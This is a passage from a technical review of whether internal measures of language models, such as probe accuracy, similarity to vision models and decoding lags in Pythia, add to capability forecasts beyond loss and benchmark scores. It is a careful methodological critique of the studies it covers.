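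Koepke and colleagues also argue that the short Wikipedia captions limited the similarity that Gröger and colleagues could measure. With new, longer captions for the same 1,024 images, calibrated CKA between language and vision rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as caption length increased, and the original captions scored lower than any of the new ones. This shows that the earlier work underestimated the similarity, but not that similarity would increase with model size if the captions were longer.

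Fine-grained agreement is much stronger between models that take the same kind of input, so the Aristotelian hypothesis may hold for them in the stricter sense too. On ImageNet, pairs of vision models that included a small model tended to share fewer neighbours than pairs of larger models. The comparison covered only six pairs, and they also differed in model family.

Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early October 2026, although Koepke and colleagues thank one of them, Phillip Isola, for discussing their disagreements. Koepke and colleagues have moderated their claims between versions of their paper. In the first version, they called the evidence for the hypothesis "fragile" and wrote that the trend with language-model strength "does not hold for newer models". In the latest version, they report stable agreement at the coarse level and describe the trend as levelling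 off.

### A forecast test on newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also ran something close to a forecasting test. They fitted a straight line to 19 language models from the 2024 study, predicting each model's similarity to DINOv2 from its score on a benchmark. They then applied the line, without refitting it, to 36 other models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They kept the original 1,024 images and $k = 10$, so the test measures coarse agreement.

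The predictions were scored with $R^2$, which is negative if the line does worse than always predicting the new models' average similarity. This is a demanding baseline because a forecaster wouldn't know that average in advance.

In an invented example, three new models have similarity scores of 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, and the line predicts 0.17, 0.19 and 0.21. The squared errors add up to $3 \times 0.03^2 = 0.0027$. Predicting the average of 0.16 for all three gives $0.02^2 + 0 + 0.02^2 = 0.0008$, so

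$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.0027}{0.0008} \approx -2.4 .$$

The line ranked the three models correctly and had the right slope, but it overestimated all three values. A negative $R^2$ therefore shows that the forecast failed, but it doesn't show that the trend has stopped.

The table gives the $R^2$ for each benchmark, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2. The last two columns come from a further check that separates base models, trained only to predict text, from post-trained models, trained further to follow instructions or reason.

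| Benchmark | 19 original models | 36 newer models | Newer base models | Newer post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
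| GSM8K (maths problems) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

On the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the line predicted the newer models' similarity scores less accurately than the average of those scores would have. On GSM8K, its typical error was about 1.7 times their standard deviation. The failure on ARC is the most informative, because the line had fitted the original models well there. On MMLU, LogiQA2 and GSM8K, it explained less than half of the variation even among the models used to fit it, so there was no reason to expect accurate predictions.

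The plots suggest that similarity has levelled off, rather than just shifted downwards. Models that outperformed Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original 19, were no more similar to DINOv2 than it was. Calibrated RSA and CKA also gave negative values on all six benchmarks. Smoothed curves through the scores of all 55 models flattened over the range of the newer ones. The CKA results add little, because the CKA trend among the original models was already weak.

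The partial success on HellaSwag and Wikitext is uncertain, because both values are positive for the mixed group of 36 models but negative for base models and post-trained models separately. This can happen if the line correctly predicts which group is more similar to DINOv2 on average but not the differences within either group. The selection of models also differs, which may matter: the two separate groups contain 45 models in total.

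The line also failed for base models, so post-training can't be the only reason the forecasts failed. Post-training may still have made the forecasts worse, since $R^2$ is lower for post-trained models on all six benchmarks. However, $R^2$ also depends on how much the models in each group vary.

The benchmarks could be part of the problem. If developers train newer models on more maths and exam-style questions, GSM8K scores can rise without a comparable improvement in general language ability. The line would then predict too much similarity. This would explain why forecasts based on Wikitext, which measures text prediction directly, did better than those based on GSM8K. Similarity would then give forecasters mostly the same information as the training loss and would not reflect the gains in reasoning.

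The test also omits the leading models of 2026. Its "newer" group includes Llama-2, which dates from 2023, and a Gemma 3 model with only 270 million parameters, so the group doesn't consist only of later and stronger models.

The range of vision models is narrower still, with four sizes of a single family, DINOv2. The plateau appeared with all four, so a single small vision model did not cause it, but Koepke and colleagues leave the effect of improving the vision and language models together to future work. They also used the short Wikipedia captions that they criticise in Gröger and colleagues' study. The plateau could mean that language models have stopped becoming more like vision models, or that newer language models already capture everything these captions convey about the pictures. Repeating the test with longer captions would help distinguish between these explanations.

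## When information becomes decodable and when a model uses it

An internal measure would help forecasters most if it changed a predictable interval before the model's behaviour did. Researchers can check for such a lag by probing each training checkpoint and testing its outputs.

A model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can decode. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes decoded properties irrelevant to a network's task well above chance, even when the properties' values were random noise. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. In another test, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues removed a property from the activations and measured the effect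 on behaviour. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

### Decoding, output and causal effect in Pythia

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. The four sets of tasks require an answer in a fixed format, and some include distracting cues or create a strong expectation of a different answer.

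At each checkpoint, Xun trained a logistic probe to decode the target and kept its direction $\hat{w}$, scaled to length 1. The model's own answer score $s$ is the logit of the correct token (the raw score that the model gives it) minus the highest logit of any other token. For both the probe and the answer score, Xun calculated the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. To measure causal effect, Xun added the same direction to the activation $a$ and averaged the change in the answer score:

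$$e(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(a + \lambda\hat{w}) - s(a)\,], \qquad z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}.$$

The mean $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and spread $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ come from pushes of the same length in random directions. A $z$ between −2 and 2 counts as no effect.

The probes had an AUC of at least 0.990 at every size and checkpoint. The table gives the AUC of the models' answer scores, which Xun published for four sizes. It also gives every causal effect below −2 or above 2.

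| Pythia model | Step 1,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 143,000 | Causal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | – | – | – | – | none |
| 410M | – | – | – | – | negative at step 2,000 |
| 1B | 0.647 | 0.583 | 0.665 | 0.711 | none |
| 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.687 | 0.857 | 0.968 | negative at steps 1,000 and 2,000 |
| 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.775 | 0.877 | 0.896 | none |
| 12B | 0.524 | 0.662 | 0.815 | 0.909 | negative at step 2,000, positive at step 8,000 |

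Probes could decode the information long before it appeared in the models' output, though the lag varied between models. The answer score's AUC passed 0.75 by step 16,000 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, by step 32,000 in the 2.8- and 12-billion-parameter models, and never in the 1-billion-parameter model. Xun concludes that output develops later in larger models, but these four models don't show a steady trend. It is also unknown when the lag began, because probe performance was already near its ceiling at the first checkpoint.

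The lag between decoding and causal effect can't be measured, because no lasting positive effect appeared at any model size. The models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed no effect in either direction. The only positive effect appeared at 12 billion parameters and was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 tests would fall outside the range by chance, so this effect may well be noise. The four negative effects, in which a push towards the answer lowered its score, are harder to dismiss because they all occurred in the first 2,000 steps.

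The measurements are also too imprecise to rule out small effects in large models. The typical effect of a random push rose from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest. Pushing by length 1 along a probe's direction never changed the answer score by more than 0.016 in any model. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 showed the same general pattern, but Xun rates this replication as weak support.

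### Why a good probe can give a poor direction for steering

By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's output clearly reflected the answer, so the model was using that information. The probe may have found a different direction from the one the model uses.

Pushing activations along an accurate probe's direction can have almost no effect even when the model uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose two neurons both rise by 1 when the answer is yes. Neuron A has a noise variance of 1, neuron B has a noise variance of 0.04, and the rest of the network uses only A. The best linear probe weights each neuron by the inverse of its noise variance, in a ratio of 1 to 25, which gives the direction (0.04, 0.999). A push of length 1 along that direction raises A by only 0.04, while a push of the same length along the difference between the average "yes" and "no" activations raises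 A by 0.71.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later computation substantially improved steering and mostly preserved detection. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which used differences between averages as steering vectors, found correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between how linearly accessible a concept was and how much steering changed the output. Xun's results therefore show that logistic probes are an unreliable source of steering directions, not that models ignore decodable information.

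A behaviour can also appear before researchers can detect a matching signal inside the model. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of one model, CrystalCoder, after brief fine-tuning on dialogue. It used an unsupervised method to find a direction for each emotion from pairs of contrasting prompts. The direction for anger resembled noise until 48 per cent of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. A supervised probe might have decoded anger earlier. Steering along the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, and steering towards sadness and disgust worked later than steering towards anger and fear.

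### The output layer's own delay

Part of the lag between decoding and output comes from the last step of a language model's computation. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout, a matrix with one row $w_v$ for each token $v$. The token's logit is the dot product of that row with the last activation $h$. Training changes both. If the activation changes by $\Delta h$ and the row by $\Delta w_v$, the logit changes by

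$$(h + \Delta h) \cdot (w_v + \Delta w_v) - h \cdot w_v .$$

When $\Delta h$ is zero, only $h \cdot \Delta w_v$ remains, so the model's answer can change even if the activation stays the same. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". When He and colleagues applied the final checkpoint's readout to the same activation, "are" scored higher.

By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model still chose between verb forms at chance. Readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on those activations. Probes trained only on the prompt's tokens or on random numbers stayed near chance, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56. These controls make this the most convincing example of information becoming decodable before the output reflects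 it.

The lag was short, however. By step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, Pythia-1B already chose the right verb 80 per cent of the time.

He and colleagues also trained small models with 31 million parameters, changing only how fast the readout learned. They compared a probe for how common the next token is with the model's own predictions. The gap between the two closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times the normal rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. The final losses were within 0.06 of one another. They ran each condition only once, and the readout holds about 42 per cent of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. Still, a training setting that barely affects the final loss can change the lag, so forecasters can't assume that a lag measured under one training recipe will hold under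 another.

### Eight tasks in small transformers

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight simple tasks at once. Billa counted a task as acquired once the model got at least half the answers right at three checkpoints in a row. For five of the sizes, Billa also trained probes on the last layer to predict each character of the correct answer.

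The table compares the model's score with the probe's at the last checkpoint before acquisition, for the smallest and largest models that Billa probed. The model's score is the percentage of whole answers it got right, and the probe's is the percentage of single characters it got right.

| Task | 405K: model, whole answers | 405K: probe, characters | 85M: model, whole answers | 85M: probe, characters |
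|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0 | 81 | 26 | 96 |
| Reversing | 2 | 83 | 0 | 77 |
| Comparing two numbers | 49 | 94 | 46 | 96 |
| Parity | 49 | 87 | 49 | 88 |
| Sorting | 34 | 98 | 45 | 99 |
| Addition | 43 | 75 | 48 | 84 |
| Remainders | 46 | 79 | 50 | 82 |
| Multiplication | 44 | 76 | 47 | 77 |

Billa concludes that the activations contain information about the answer before the model can produce it. But some of the gaps may come from differences in scoring. Additions at this level have two- or three-digit answers. If errors on different digits were independent, getting 75 per cent of digits right would mean getting between 42 per cent ($0.75^3$) and 56 per cent ($0.75^2$) of whole answers right. The smallest model's 43 per cent is within that range.

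Spelling also inflates the scores for two tasks. The answer to a parity question is "ODD" or "EVEN". If the scores include every letter, a probe that guesses the first letter and then completes the word would average one error in seven letters and score 86 per cent. The probes in the table scored 87 and 88 per cent. For comparisons, where the answer is almost always "LESS" or "GREATER", the same strategy would score 91 per cent.

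The gap for sorting is more convincing. If errors were independent, 98 per cent accuracy on single characters would make about 90 per cent of five-number lists correct, but the smallest model got only 34 per cent right.

### When the probe does part of the task

A probe is trained on correct answers, so it may learn to do part of the task instead of reading a result that the model has already computed. For example, if the task is to compare two-digit numbers and the activations contain the digits $a, b$ and $c, d$ but not the result of the comparison, a linear probe can make the comparison itself by calculating $10a + b - 10c - d$ and checking whether it is positive.

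A probe on an untrained copy of the network would show this, because random layers can preserve the digits without comparing the numbers. Billa acknowledges that the probes' high scores before training, such as those on comparisons, reflect what the probe can learn by itself. In *Shared Is Not Enough* (2026), an untrained network had a higher median probe score than every trained one. Scoring the model's output on the same characters as the probe, after the same preceding characters, would remove the mismatch between scoring whole answers and scoring single characters.

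A high score on an internal measure can reflect only a small signal once it is compared with a control. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports an internal measure of 93.25 when the model solved only 2.5 per cent of new two-step problems. The control measure was 88.5, so the relevant difference was 4.75.

The effort needed to train a probe can also help separate real information from memorisation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* cites a case in which probes scored 97.5 per cent on real labels and 91.9 per cent on control labels. Voita and Titov instead measured how many bits they needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which reflects the effort of learning them. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the control labels took 470.

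### Warnings without a probe

The length of the lag in Billa's models also depends on how one measures behaviour. The log-probability that a model assigned to the correct answer passed the midpoint of its total rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50 per cent. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 per cent, so Billa doesn't count reaching it as acquiring the task. But a forecaster could use it as an early warning without a probe, so a probe would have to improve on that warning to be useful for forecasting.

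Billa proposes another early sign, RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. It fell sharply and then partly recovered early in training, before models learned any of the hard tasks. But it fell early for every task, so the fall would precede anything the models learned later. RankMe did no better than chance at predicting which of several similarly difficult tasks a model would learn first.

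A test on logical deduction in Pythia has the same weakness, because the supposed warning sign appeared whether or not lasting improvement followed. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the fall and recovery came about 49,000 steps before accuracy improved, and accuracy ended at 50 per cent. The 410-million-parameter model showed a similar fall, but its accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then dropped to 4 per cent.

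### Representation and prediction improving together

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) found no clear lag between information becoming decodable and the model using it, in a setting where the ideal representation is known exactly. He trained 16 transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, to predict sequences from a random process with three hidden states and three symbols. An ideal predictor assigns a probability to each hidden state, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and updates these beliefs after every symbol. The possible beliefs form a triangle, which is a type of simplex.

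Farrugia-Roberts trained linear probes to decode the ideal beliefs from the transformers' last layer. He measured the probes' squared error and how far the transformers' loss exceeded that of the ideal predictor. Over 10 million training steps, both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws, meaning that each tenfold increase in steps reduced them by about the same factor. He cautions that each curve seems to have stretches with different exponents, and that the results don't show whether better representations cause better predictions. All the transformers are the same size, so scale here means training steps.

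The task's design also closely connects the two errors. If $b_i$ is the belief that the process is in state $i$, the ideal probability of the matching symbol is $p_i = 0.114 + 0.659\,b_i$. Anyone who knows the ideal predictions can therefore calculate the beliefs, so we expect a transformer that predicts well to carry information about them.

The smooth trend ended about 50 million steps into a single run of 100 million, when the probe's error began to rise. The error then appeared to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the transformer may approach a representation slightly different from the ideal one. For example, suppose the ideal is a one-dimensional value of 0.1 and the transformer's representation moves from 1 towards 0. Its squared distance from the ideal falls from 0.81 to 0 as it passes 0.1, then rises to 0.01. A forecaster could mistake that rise for the model getting worse.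 However, a fitted version of this explanation did not match the measured curves.

Probe accuracy and performance also rose together in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), but only in the second half of training. About 20 per cent of the way through, the model wrote the same nine-command program whatever the request, so the probes had only trivial states to decode. Probe scores reached their lowest point later, as the programs became more varied, so a falling score early in training could mean the model was improving.

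### Training a network to be decodable

If decodability itself improves performance, making a network more decodable should improve its predictions. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, tested this on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. A recurrent network received only distances to the nearest obstacles and predicted what it would receive next. Zahorodnii added the error of linear probes for world variables, such as the bird's height and speed, to the training loss:

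$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{probe}} .$$

Prediction loss fell as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 64. A network with the probe term predicted about as well as one twice its size without the term. The slope of the loss curve against network size stayed the same. If loss follows $aN^{-b}$ for a network of size $N$, the probe term changes it to about $a(2N)^{-b}$, which is lower by the same factor at every size.

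This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Zahorodnii changed the training and then measured the result. But the probe term also gives the network true values that it otherwise never receives, and it made training more stable. With the probe term, 62.5 per cent of networks with 256 hidden units finished a long training run without breaking down, compared with 10 per cent without it. The benefit could come from the extra information or the stability rather than from linear decodability. If a nonlinear probe trained on the same values gave the same benefit, the benefit would not depend on the probe being linear.

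Ordinary networks in the same experiment, trained without the probe term, also learned to predict, but decodability did not increase on some measures. Zahorodnii left some world variables out of the probe term. Those variables were more decodable than in an untrained network only when training included the probe term for the other variables. A forecaster who tracked their decodability in ordinary networks would have missed the improvement in prediction.

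### The lead time that these results support

These studies don't support a general estimate of how long a model takes to use information after it becomes decodable. At step 1,000, Xun's probes gave nearly the same result for every Pythia model, but the answer score later reached an AUC of 0.968 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and only 0.711 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Nobody could have predicted from those probe scores which of the two would improve more, or when. A probe can help predict timing only while its score is still changing.

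For subject-verb agreement, which has the best controls, information was decodable before the model used it for only a small part of training. Longer lags, such as the 49,000 steps for logical deduction, are measured from signals that also appear in models that never master the task. He et al. warn that early outputs can lead researchers to underestimate what a model encodes, while a probe alone would lead them to overestimate what it can express.

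A lag within one training run also helps developers more than outside forecasters, who usually have access only to finished models. Outsiders would benefit more if information could be decoded from a small model but appeared only in the output of larger ones. Xun's results partly fit this pattern. The information was decodable in the finished 1-billion-parameter model but poorly reflected in its output, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model's output reflected it well. But the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models ended with lower scores than the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and nothing in the probe results suggested that they would.

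## Whether these trends can serve as separate axes for forecasting

The table compares the main candidates for a capability axis, with sizes in parameters.

| Measure | Models | Shape of the trend | Floor or artefact | Ceiling | Test on newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for places and dates | 3 Llama-2 models, 7B to 70B | Rises at each size, curve unclear | Spelling alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.16 to 0.61 | Unknown, at most 1 | None |
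| Board probes, Othello | Models with 1 to 8 layers | Rises, then flattens at 99.5% | 81% without working out flips | 100%, nearly reached | None |
| Board probes, chess | 2 models, 25M and 50M | 99.1%, then 99.6% | 75% in an untrained network | 100%, nearly reached | None |
| Grammar probes | 25 models, 14M to 14B | Rises, with wide scatter | A fixed number of training sentences may favour large models | 67 sets, and the best model passes 63 | None |
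| Probes for known facts (AUC) | 4 Pythia models, 70M to 12B | Rises up to 1.4B, then flat | 0.5 by chance | Unknown, at most 1 | None |
| Probes for Pythia's answers (AUC) | 6 models, 160M to 12B | Flat at 0.99 or more | 0.5 by chance | 1, nearly reached | None |
| Neighbours shared with vision models | 55 language models, including 270M and 70B | Rises, then levels off | 0.01 by chance | Unknown, limited by captions | Forecast failed on 4 of 6 benchmarks |
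| CKA with vision models | The same 55 | Weak after calibration | Grows with width and depth | 1 | Forecast failed on all 6 |
| CKA of word directions between language models | 23 models, 160M to 32B | Rises up to about 1B, then flat | 0.64 from output vectors alone | 1, with scores near 0.78 | None |
| Similarity to robot movements | 8 vision-language models | Not measured against size | Unknown | Unknown | Correlation of 0.68 with later success |

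Few of these trends are smooth and still have room to continue. The grammar probes cover more models than any other probes, but individual models scatter widely around the trend. Most of the other measures cover too few model sizes, are almost at their ceiling or have already levelled off.

Training several models of each size would help separate trend from noise. *PolyPythias* (2025), which analyses fifty training runs, finds that larger models give higher probe scores. It also suggests that small models can be used to reliably predict how stable larger models' representations are during training, but this finding does not cover what the models can do.

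Neighbour overlap is the measure least affected by artefacts of model size, since its trend barely changed when Gröger and colleagues calibrated it. Board probes are also sound if their labels are relative to the player whose turn it is. The probes themselves may account for part of the trends for places, dates and grammar.

Only the comparisons with vision models have been properly tested on newer language models, and the line fitted to older models predicted the newer ones badly. The robot result is more encouraging but rests on only eight models. For most of the measures, nobody has tested whether adding them to loss, size and benchmark scores improves forecasts.

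### Controlling for language-modelling score

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how to calculate it by regressing each quantity on the third and correlating the prediction errors. The paper controls for layer and dataset, but the same method works for model size or loss.

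The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Let $s$ be a model's similarity score, $q$ its language-modelling score and $b$ its benchmark score. Suppose similarity correlates 0.85 with language-modelling score, the benchmark correlates 0.90 with language-modelling score, and similarity correlates 0.80 with the benchmark. The last figure looks impressive, but the partial correlation is small:

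$$r_{sb \cdot q} = \frac{r_{sb} - r_{sq}\,r_{bq}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sq}^2)(1 - r_{bq}^2)}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.85 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.85^2)(1 - 0.90^2)}} = 0.15 .$$

If similarity correlated 0.85 with the benchmark instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.37.

Even a partial correlation of 0.37 would improve forecasts only modestly. Language-modelling score alone explains 81 per cent of the variation in the benchmark ($0.90^2$). Adding similarity raises this to 81.4 per cent if the partial correlation is 0.15, which reduces the typical forecast error by about 1 per cent. If the partial correlation is 0.37, the share explained rises to 83.6 per cent and the error falls by about 7 per cent.

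Current studies are too small to tell these two cases apart. With 12 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from 0.42 to 0.94, which includes 0.85. It takes about 30 independent models to distinguish a partial correlation of 0.37 from zero, and about 170 to distinguish one of 0.15. Models from one family share data and design, so a study that includes several from the same family would need more.

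A positive partial correlation also doesn't prove that there is a second axis. If one underlying capability drives all three scores, each score measures it with some noise, and every pair correlates at 0.85, the partial correlation is still $(0.85 - 0.85^2)/(1 - 0.85^2) = 0.46$. Similarity would improve the forecast by adding a second noisy measurement of that capability, but a second benchmark could provide the same benefit.

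### Published studies that control for size

The clearest control for size comes from research on how language models share representations between languages. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared four measures of this sharing on 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in up to nine other languages. The average score in those languages measures how well the model transfers what it learned in English.

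One of the measures, Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), resembles mutual kNN. It finds the five nearest neighbours of each token and scores how often they come from other languages and how widely they are spread across those languages. Average Neuron-Wise Correlation (ANC) measures how similarly each neuron responds to a sentence and its translation. The third measure fits a statistical cluster to each language and counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. The last column of the table comes from shuffling the transfer scores within each model family.

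| Measure | Correlation with transfer | After controlling for parameter count | Within-family p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Language clusters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

This is good evidence that an internal measure can add information beyond parameter count, but parameter count is a weak control here because the models' training data also differed. The OPT models were trained on 180 billion tokens of mostly English text, and the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Multilingual training text would raise both sharing and transfer at any model size. Without OPT, the correlation for ILO falls to 0.78.

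The within-family test removes most of this problem, and only ILO passes it. That result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because Holmström and colleagues ran the test on four measures. A simple correction for this raises the p-value from 0.014 to 0.056. They also did not control for training loss or test the relationship on models left out of the analysis.

ILO compares languages inside one model, so its success doesn't show that similarity between models would work as well. Like the robot score, ILO measures structure that the task directly needs. A model that places an English sentence near its French translation should apply English training to French more easily. Similarity to a vision model has no direct link to maths problems.

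Other controls are less direct. Chen and colleagues controlled for size when they compared Pythia with Mamba and RWKV-4, and found that more similar pairs still had larger gaps in retrieval. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes work from 2022 on predicting how well models would do after fine-tuning on six language-understanding tasks. Three selected probe scores gave lower errors than random features, so the probes carried useful information. A forecaster would also want to know whether they predict better than the loss does.

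### Linear structure as a common cause

Probe accuracy and similarity could both be readings of the same thing. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, argue that models resemble one another because they encode the same attributes of the same objects linearly. They write the activation for an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,(z \odot m) + \eta .$$

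The vector $z$ has a 1 for each attribute present in the input and a 0 for each one absent, and it is the same for every model. The weights $m$ measure how strongly a given model expresses each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies $m$ and $z$ entry by entry. The matrix $A$ holds one direction per attribute, and $\eta$ is noise.

If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the similarity of two inputs depends mainly on the attributes they share. With four equally weighted attributes per input, two inputs that share three have a similarity of about 0.75 in every model. If models weight attributes differently, exact distances will vary between them, but inputs that share many attributes will still be close in all of them. This would explain why neighbours are more consistent across models than overall geometry is.

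A linear probe for an attribute estimates that attribute's direction in a model's representations, so less noise in those representations makes the probe more accurate. It also makes representations more similar across models. If larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in having less noise, the two trends have the same cause, and a forecaster should treat them as one axis.

To test the argument, Bangachev and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to 30 sets of representations from language, vision and other models. These small networks rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The sparse versions usually shared more neighbours than the original activations, especially when the models took different kinds of input. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. Agreement fell roughly in proportion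 to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency, as sampling error does.

They then tried to predict the similarity of all 435 pairs from properties such as size, training data and release year. Two models tended to be more alike when both had trained on a lot of data and when both were recent. Similarity may therefore partly reflect the amount of training data and the release date, which forecasters can often look up without examining the model itself.

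None of this work directly compares probe accuracy with similarity across language models. The closest evidence is from Huh and colleagues, who found that among 78 vision models, those with better linear-probe scores had more similar representations. Li and Kim's grammar study and Koepke and colleagues' similarity study both include Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, so a first comparison would need little new work.

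Probe accuracy for a particular property can still diverge from representational similarity. The sparse autoencoders for text models describe each input with 32 active features. If a model lost one of 32 equally weighted attributes, the similarity between two inputs that share it would change by about 0.03, but the accuracy of a probe for that attribute would fall to chance. Holmström and colleagues found that two directions held 98 per cent of the variance in some layers of several models, but a probe restricted to those directions could not identify the language of the input. A probe on the remaining directions was 96 to 99 per cent accurate. CKA can easily miss information like this in low-variance directions.

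Representational similarity and the average accuracy of many probes most plausibly form one broad axis, which probably overlaps heavily with training loss. Probes for specific properties are more likely to add information to a forecast, but only for capabilities that depend on those properties.

### Forecasts from behaviour

Any internal measure has to compete with forecasts based on what models do. Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws in 2024. They put the benchmark scores of many models in a table and reduced it to three principal components, so that three numbers $s_1, s_2, s_3$ summarise each model. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, a logistic curve then converts these numbers into a score on a new task:

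$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3 + c), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} .$$

These forecasts were more accurate than ones based on compute or parameter count, and they worked for some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly. The first component alone explains about 80 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores. An internal measure that mostly follows general capability will add little, because the first component already captures that capability.

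Later work refines the method. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for differences between model families. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills in missing scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and describes observational scaling laws as the better choice for predicting a stronger model's performance from that of weaker ones.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods on 38 models sorted by release date, fitting each method to older models and scoring it on the next group. The best method predicted the first principal component from the release date, then the benchmark score from that component. Its root-mean-square error for leading models was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for predicting the score directly from training compute and 12.5 for predicting it directly from the release date.

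They also forecast that by January 2026, agents with a simple setup would score 54 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and agents with the best setup would score 87 per cent. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 27.6 per cent of the benchmark's problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If models failed all of them, the highest possible score would be 84 per cent, below the 87 per cent forecast. Faults like this affect forecasts of behaviour but would not affect an internal measure.

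Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the benchmark score that 98 per cent of models stay below at a given amount of training compute. When they fitted this limit to one period and tested it on the next, the share of models below it was within 2 percentage points of 98 per cent on four of six benchmarks. Maths scores kept rising past the limit. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single fixed limit that ignores compute. They compared periods only where the ranges of compute overlapped, so these tests concern newer models rather than larger ones.

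Forecasts within a training run can be more precise. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on past training runs to predict the accuracy curves of new ones. After seeing the first 20 per cent of a run, it predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. A logistic curve based on loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss.

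Their study also shows how to test whether a measure adds information. They trained one version of the network on past accuracies alone, another that also received the average loss, and a third that received the loss on individual tokens.

| Average error in percentage points | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies alone | 0.92 | 2.11 |
| With average loss | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| With token-level loss | 0.51 | 2.02 |

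Adding token-level loss nearly halved the forecast error on HellaSwag but barely reduced it on MMLU. Adding average loss made the HellaSwag forecast worse, so a relevant measure can hurt a forecast if it is added in the wrong form. Researchers could compare forecasts with and without a probe or similarity score in the same way. This would test more directly than a partial correlation whether the score adds information.

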